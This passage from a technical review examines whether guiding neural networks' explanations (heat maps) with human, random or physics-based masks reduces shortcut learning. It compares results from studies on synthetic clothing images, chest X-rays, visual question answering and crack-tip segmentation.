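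In the paper's detailed results, this network did worse on landbirds on water than on waterbirds on land, which the paper calls the worst group. Its accuracy on landbirds on water rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%. An ordinary network guided at its last layer improved more evenly, from 53.7% to 60.7% on waterbirds on land and from 39.6% to 56.1% on landbirds on water.

Rao and colleagues then reversed the task, training the networks to identify the background and marking everything outside the box as relevant. The training images and their split into two classes stayed the same, so only the masks indicated which part of the image to use. With guidance, the B-cos network's overall accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.6%, but an ordinary network guided at the pixels fell from 78.1% to 75.1%.

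### Newer comparisons

More recent benchmarks also tend to use planted or known shortcuts. Ghitu and colleagues (2025) tested their neighbourhood version of the gradient penalty on Decoy MNIST, a new synthetic medical image dataset and three real-world datasets. They report about 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods and an average accuracy gain of 6 points. They also found that masks for a fifth of the training examples could be enough.

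For graphs, Younesian and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit depends on the type of network. In one of their comparisons, masks clearly improved every type except GraphSAGE. They trained without early stopping so that networks had time to overfit to the shortcut, and the test accuracy of an unguided GIN network dropped sharply.

The ranking of the methods is not settled either. In Friedrich and colleagues' tests, the input-gradient penalty did as well as counterexamples, but Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) found that editing training images improved accuracy more than penalizing attributions did.

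### No ranking of global against local guidance

Every method in the tables by Gao et al. and Friedrich et al. guides single predictions, as do Rao et al.'s four losses, so these results can't show whether global or local guidance works better.

The available data make this gap hard to close. Gao and colleagues list 24 public datasets with human explanations, covering images, text, molecules and questions about images. In all of them, the annotations mark pixels, words, sentences or parts of a molecule in individual examples, sometimes with a written explanation. None is listed as including an importance value for a feature across the whole dataset or an expert's corrections to a set of rules. To test global guidance on these tasks, researchers would first have to collect that information.

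## Does a more plausible explanation mean the model relies on better evidence?

A more plausible explanation does not reliably mean that the model relies on better evidence. When Dembinsky and colleagues compared several ways of guiding a network, the methods that moved heat maps furthest onto the right object did little to stop the network from using shortcuts. A method that edits the training images reduced shortcut use more but improved the heat maps less. Earlier studies of chest X-rays and of answering questions about images also found that plausibility and accuracy improve together in some cases but not in others.

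### How a heat map can change more than the model

Training can lower a loss on explanations in two ways. The network can stop using the shortcut, or it can keep using it and change only its slopes near the training examples. Take a model of a digit's strokes $x_1$ and the shade of the square $x_2$ that computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_2 + 0.01\,\sin(1800\,x_1)$$

At $x_1 = 0$, the gradient is 18 for the strokes and 2 for the shade, so 90% of the attribution falls on the strokes. But the second term always lies between −0.01 and 0.01, so changing the strokes can move the output by at most 0.02, while raising the shade from 0 to 1 moves it by 2. A network is unlikely to learn this exact function, but a loss on the gradient's distribution at that point would be as low for this function as for a model that really depends on the strokes.

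Dembinsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers manipulated heat maps without changing the model's behaviour to the same degree. They compare the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimise it directly.

### Clothing with three kinds of shortcut

To measure the model's behaviour separately from its explanations, Dembinsky and colleagues built images with shortcuts they controlled. They pasted pictures of ten types of clothing, at random sizes, angles and positions, onto small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset with ten classes. They then added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a background photograph from a class linked to the garment's label, or a colour cast over the whole image.

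The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. In one test set, it matched the label as often as in training. In the other, the shortcut was random, so it matched the label only 10% of the time. Dembinsky and colleagues trained two networks, a convolutional ResNet18 from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on other photographs. They used the four VisFIS objectives separately and together. Sufficiency and uncertainty edit the input, while invariance and alignment constrain the input gradient.

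On images with random shortcuts, editing the input raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Constraining attributions raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, but increased the share of attribution that fell on the garment by up to 14 points.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from sufficiency, which trains the network to recognise the garment on a plain background. It helped most with the coloured square and with strongly linked backgrounds, because removing everything around the garment also removes these shortcuts. It helped less with a colour cast, which stays on the garment. None of the objectives made much difference on images without a shortcut. The transformer showed the same pattern, but it had less room to improve because it started from a higher accuracy.

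The way the researchers chose the weight of each objective may exaggerate the gains. According to the main text, they tried five weights and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the test set with random shortcuts, although an appendix says they used the validation set. If none of the five weights had any effect and their results varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the five would still appear to gain about 1.2 points on average. Chance could explain much of a 1.6-point gain, but it could hardly explain a 4.8-point gain.

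The attribution constraints may also have been too weak. The invariance penalty was up to a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, and its weight never exceeded 1, whereas Ross and colleagues recommend making the two terms about equal. Dembinsky and colleagues consider the range of weights they tested sufficient because even small weights changed the heat maps and larger ones added little. But a larger weight might still have changed the networks' behaviour.

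### Testing the garment and the shortcut separately

A more direct test of what a network relies on is to show it only one kind of evidence. For the foreground-only test, Dembinsky and colleagues kept the garment and replaced everything else with the average colour of the dataset. For the shortcut-only test, they kept the square, the background or the colour cast and removed the garment. They then subtracted one accuracy from the other:

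$$\Phi = A_{\text{garment}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

A positive $\Phi$ means that the network is more accurate with the garment alone than with the shortcut alone. $\Phi$ can rise even when the network gets worse at recognising garments, so the researchers also looked at the two accuracies separately. For example, if guidance lowers accuracy from 60% to 50% with the garment alone and from 80% to 40% with the shortcut alone, $\Phi$ rises from −20 to +10 points. Uncertainty often had this kind of effect, reducing accuracy on both tests.

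The unguided ResNet18 did better with the coloured square alone than with the garment alone at all three link strengths. With backgrounds and colour casts, it relied mostly on the garment when the link was weak and more on the shortcut as the link strengthened. Sufficiency produced the most consistent shift towards the garment, mainly for squares and strongly linked backgrounds. Invariance and alignment had smaller and less consistent effects.

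However, the foreground-only test favours the sufficiency objective, which trains the network on the same kind of image, garments against the dataset's average colour. Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with this format. Accuracy on images with random shortcuts is better evidence that the network's behaviour changed, because those images look like ordinary training images.

### Heat maps that improve without the behaviour

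Dembinsky and colleagues measured plausibility as the share of absolute attribution inside the garment's outline, using six explainers. Invariance and alignment increased this share the most. The increase was clearest with input gradients, which they had used in training, and with two other gradient-based explainers. It was weaker and less consistent with LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which hide parts of the image. Friedrich and colleagues also found that results depended on the explainer.

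To measure faithfulness, they used the decaying degradation score. A program replaces pixels step by step, once from the most to the least relevant according to the heat map and once in the opposite order. After each step it records 1 if the network still makes its original prediction and 0 if not. If the heat map is right, the prediction should change early in the first run and late in the second. With $M_i$ for the first run, $L_i$ for the second and $n$ steps, the score is

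$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

The weights $w_i$ shrink with each step, so early changes count most. The table shows two invented models with four steps. The first relies on a small square. The second relies on a garment that covers half of the image and is still recognisable when half of the garment is removed. Both heat maps rank the evidence correctly.

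| | 25% replaced | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the step | 1 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.02 | |
| Square: most relevant pixels first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Square: least relevant pixels first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.55 |
| Garment: most relevant pixels first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Garment: least relevant pixels first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |

A network that uses a shortcut can therefore have a very faithful heat map. The unguided ResNet18 often had high faithfulness scores, and guidance did not consistently raise or lower them.

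The ResNet18 trained with all four objectives on images where the square matched the label 95% of the time became more accurate when the squares were random. It also recognised more garments shown without the square, did worse when shown only the square, and produced heat maps that shifted towards the garment. Guidance worked by these measures, but the faithfulness score fell with every explainer. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that training changed the heat maps more than it changed the network's behaviour, so the heat maps now understated how much the network still used the square.

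The invented example suggests that the score can also fall because a network switches from compact evidence to evidence spread over many pixels, even if the heat map is perfect both times. Two results fit this explanation. The score also fell for occlusion, which directly measures how the output changes when part of the image is covered. In the test with strongly linked backgrounds, it fell with all six explainers after training with sufficiency alone, which never optimises a heat map. Training on partly blanked images may also make a network's predictions less sensitive to replaced pixels, although the test led to similar conclusions when pixels were filled with random noise instead of the average colour. The lower score is consistent with a misleading explanation but doesn't prove that the explanation is misleading.

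The study has other limits. Its images are synthetic, and natural shortcuts are rarely so easy to separate from the object. Both attribution constraints used the input gradient, which describes the model only at a single point, so other explainers might give better results. For the combined objective, Dembinsky and colleagues reused the weights that had worked best for each objective alone, and searching for new weights might have improved it.

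### Chest X-rays without a better heat map

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, had already found a similar mismatch in medical images. They began with artificial images in which the number of crosses, one or two, determined the class. The position of a small box also indicated the class in the training images, but it indicated the opposite class in the test images. The unguided network misclassified the test images, and the methods that moved its heat maps away from the box also improved its predictions.

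They then built two tasks from real X-rays:

- **Enlarged hearts.** The images came from two medical centres. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one centre and 90% of the healthy ones from the other. The test images reversed this. A circular mask told the network to ignore the edges of the image, where the centres differed.
- **Pneumonia.** The X-ray beam had passed through the patient either from front to back or from back to front. One direction was far more common among sick patients in training, and the other in the test. Boxes marked the affected areas of the lungs.

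Some of their methods penalise gradients outside the mask. Another, called ActDiff, also gives the network a copy of each image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalises differences between its internal representations of the original and the copy. A simpler control trains the network only on the shuffled copies. The table shows AUROC (0.5 is chance) and the overlap (IoU) between the mask and the input-gradient map, averaged over ten runs.

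| Training method | Enlarged hearts: AUROC, IoU | Pneumonia: AUROC, IoU |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77, 0.38 | 0.56, 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.08 |
| GradMask, a gradient penalty | 0.74, 0.57 | 0.49, 0.17 |

On enlarged hearts, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUROC and heat map overlap, but training on shuffled copies gave the highest AUROC without a better heat map. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than chance, so a doctor choosing between these two pneumonia models by their heat maps would have picked the worse classifier.

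The overlap scores for pneumonia are low in every row. Viviano and colleagues highlighted as many pixels as the mask contained. If the mask covers a share $m$ of the image, a random heat map has an expected overlap of about $m/(2-m)$, or 0.05 when $m$ is a tenth. Small differences, such as the change from 0.10 to 0.08, may therefore mean little, but the large gain in AUROC did not require a more plausible map.

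They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation isn't always confined to one part of the image. For example, the direction of the X-ray beam may change how the lungs look. A mask over the lungs would then include the shortcut, much as the outline of a garment includes its colour cast. They also caution that their datasets were small, with unusually large differences between training and test data.

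The gains depended on the researchers choosing settings with validation images that reversed the shortcut. When they instead used validation images with the same shortcut as the training images and set every guidance weight to 1, ActDiff scored 0.33 on pneumonia, below the unguided network's 0.37. Guidance could also reduce performance when there was no shortcut to remove. On enlarged hearts, with patients drawn evenly from both centres, ActDiff lowered AUROC from 0.93 to 0.63, although a wider search that allowed a weight close to zero restored it.

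### Random regions work as well as human ones

HINT, which trains a model to rank image regions as people do, raised accuracy on questions whose common answers change between training and test. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the human regions caused this gain. They retrained HINT and a related method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), with wrong regions. In some runs they reversed the human scores, so that irrelevant regions counted as important. In others they assigned random scores, either once or anew in every pass through the data.

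The table shows accuracy on questions of this kind and on a dataset where the common answers stay the same.

| Regions used in training | Answers change: HINT, SCR | Answers stay the same: HINT, SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1%, 40.1% | 64.4%, 64.4% |
| Human | 48.2%, 49.1% | 61.3%, 61.3% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0%, 49.2% | 60.3%, 59.1% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1%, 49.1% | 59.5%, 61.4% |
| Random, changing | 48.1%, 49.2% | 59.4%, 61.5% |

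When the answers changed, training on wrong regions worked as well as training on human ones. For each method, models trained on human regions and models trained on wrong regions were right or wrong on the same questions about 90% of the time. Shrestha and colleagues found no significant difference between these guided models, but all of them differed clearly from the unguided model.

They attribute the gain to a general disruption of training that makes the model forget which answers are common. HINT with human regions lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%. To test this idea, they replaced the regions with a penalty that asks the model to give every possible answer a score of zero, including the correct one. For the correct answer with score $p$, the two parts of the loss add up to

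$$-\log p - \log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.5$, so the model can't become confident without paying for it. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, this penalty reached 48.9% without any explanations or human annotations.

Human regions made the explanations more plausible without a corresponding gain in accuracy. With HINT, in about 30% of cases, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three that people considered most relevant. This share was lower with the wrong regions. On the dataset where the answers stayed the same, HINT scored almost two points higher with human regions than with random ones, which suggests that the content of the human regions had some effect. SCR showed no such advantage.

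In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) dispute how much such tests can show about the methods. These models receive an image as a set of features computed by another system, and the features often lack the information that the correct region should contain. If a question is about a red cup but the features for the cup's region do not represent a cup, directing the model there cannot help. They report that the methods work much better when the evaluation corrects for this. Their objection could explain why human regions were no better than random ones, but not why random regions helped.

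### When plausibility does go with accuracy

VisFIS passed the random-mask test that HINT failed. With random masks in place of human ones, its accuracy fell below that of an unguided model on all three datasets used by Ying and colleagues. On natural photographs from the GQA dataset, with a changed mix of questions, its accuracy was 34.9% with human masks, 31.8% without guidance and 29.9% with random masks. The content of the masks therefore matters. But two of the four objectives hide parts of the image according to the mask, and a random mask can hide the evidence needed for the answer, so the result doesn't show that aligning the heat maps caused the gain.

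Ying and colleagues argue that plausibility correlates with accuracy when explanations are also faithful. They sorted about 4 million predictions by models trained on computer-generated scenes into three groups by how faithful the explanation was. In the most faithful group, predictions with the most plausible explanations were right about 90% of the time, and those with the least plausible explanations about 12.5%. In the least faithful group, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy.

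This result is reasonable, since a model will often answer wrongly when a heat map correctly shows that it used the wrong object. But Ying and colleagues note that the relationship isn't necessarily causal. For instance, a question about a single large object may be easier both to answer and to explain.

The relationship also holds between predictions, but a developer usually has to choose between models. Across models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. The full VisFIS method was the most accurate when the mix of questions changed, yet its explanations agreed less with the human masks than the unguided model's did, scoring 22.7 compared with 28.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in ranking. Using alignment alone raised agreement to 37.2 but improved accuracy less.

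Measures of explanation quality did not help predict how accurately models would answer a changed mix of questions. Accuracy on ordinary test questions had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the changed mix. Adding plausibility and faithfulness as predictors changed the correlation to 0.861.

Alignment helped slightly more than sufficiency in this study, while Dembinsky and colleagues found the opposite, and the type of shortcut may explain the difference. Removing everything except the garment from the clothing images often removes the shortcut, but in questions about images, the shortcut is partly in the wording of the question, which remains after the irrelevant regions are removed.

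### Targets from physics

Human masks record where people think the evidence is. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) used a physical theory instead. Their network marks the tip of a crack in a metal sheet, using measurements of how far each point on the sheet has moved under load. Fracture mechanics predicts the stress around the tip, so they trained the network so that its heat map would match areas of high stress.

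They compared two physical targets, one that marks high-stress areas with a sharp boundary and one that fades gradually, with two deliberately misleading ones in the corners of the image. Each target had ten training runs. The labelled data consisted of only 166 samples for each side of the crack, with one side used for training and the other for validation. The table shows three measures:

- The segmentation loss compares the marked area with the true crack tip. Lower is better.
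- The reliability is the share of predictions that mark exactly one connected area, measured on a sheet with a different geometry and load.
- The deletion score measures how long the prediction survives as noise covers the most relevant pixels first. Lower means a more faithful heat map.

| Target for the heat map | Segmentation loss | Reliability | Deletion score before and after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
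| Stress, sharp boundary | 0.67 | 94% | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| Stress, gradual | 0.67 | 67% | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| Misleading square | 0.70 | 78% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| Misleading corners | 0.72 | 85% | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| No guidance | 0.72 | 86% | 0.60 → 0.60 |

With the sharp stress target, the network made better predictions and its heat maps became more faithful. This result is the best evidence here that constraining an explanation can help when the target reflects what causes the measurements, which is why Dembinsky and colleagues cite it.

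With the misleading targets, by contrast, training moved the heat maps towards the corners, though less completely than it had moved them towards the stress field. It also made the heat maps less faithful. The segmentation loss stayed about as good as without guidance. A developer who believed the corners mattered would have found these heat maps more convincing, even though the network was no better at finding cracks.

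Even a physical target and a more faithful heat map didn't guarantee robustness. The gradual target had the best deletion score but the lowest reliability, with large differences between runs. Reliability is also a limited measure, since a network that always marks one area in the wrong place would score 100%. The sheet used for this test had no labels, so Talies and colleagues couldn't check whether the marked positions were correct.

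The comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from physics. The stress pattern is centred on the crack tip a person annotated, so the physical target also gives the network the rough location of the correct answer. The misleading targets are always in the corners, so they do not give this information. Using a plain disc around the crack tip as the target would separate the two effects. If the disc worked equally well, the benefit would come from repeating the label over a larger area.

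### Does the result carry over to global guidance?

Dembinsky and colleagues tested only local objectives, so applying their result to global guidance is an inference. The result should carry over when developers enforce a general statement through the attributions of each example, because the loss then has the same form as a local objective. Talies and colleagues' method does this by using one stress pattern, with the same physical constants, for every sample.

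Penalizing the average attribution protects against shortcuts no better than penalizing each example's attribution. When the target is zero, the global penalty is at most the average local penalty, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. A network that has a small local penalty but still uses the shortcut therefore also has a small global penalty. Correcting a surrogate adds another source of error, because its rules may not describe the evidence the network uses.

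Some of the evidence on global statements is more encouraging. Liu and Avci's penalty nearly closed the gaps between identity terms in otherwise identical sentences, a comparison that tests behaviour directly. Erion and colleagues' gains from a gene graph disappeared when they randomised its links, so the content of the prior mattered for accuracy, whereas in HINT the choice of regions did not. Neither result shows that averaging attributions would counter the shortcuts in the clothing images.

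Those images could provide such a test. The coloured square is always in the upper-left corner, so one mask could cover it in every image. A developer could penalise the average attribution in that corner, then use the shortcut-only test to check whether the network still relies on the square. No such mask exists for a colour cast, but a program could carry out the instruction to ignore it by randomly recolouring every training image. If the local results are a guide, recolouring should change the network's behaviour more than a penalty on its average heat map would.
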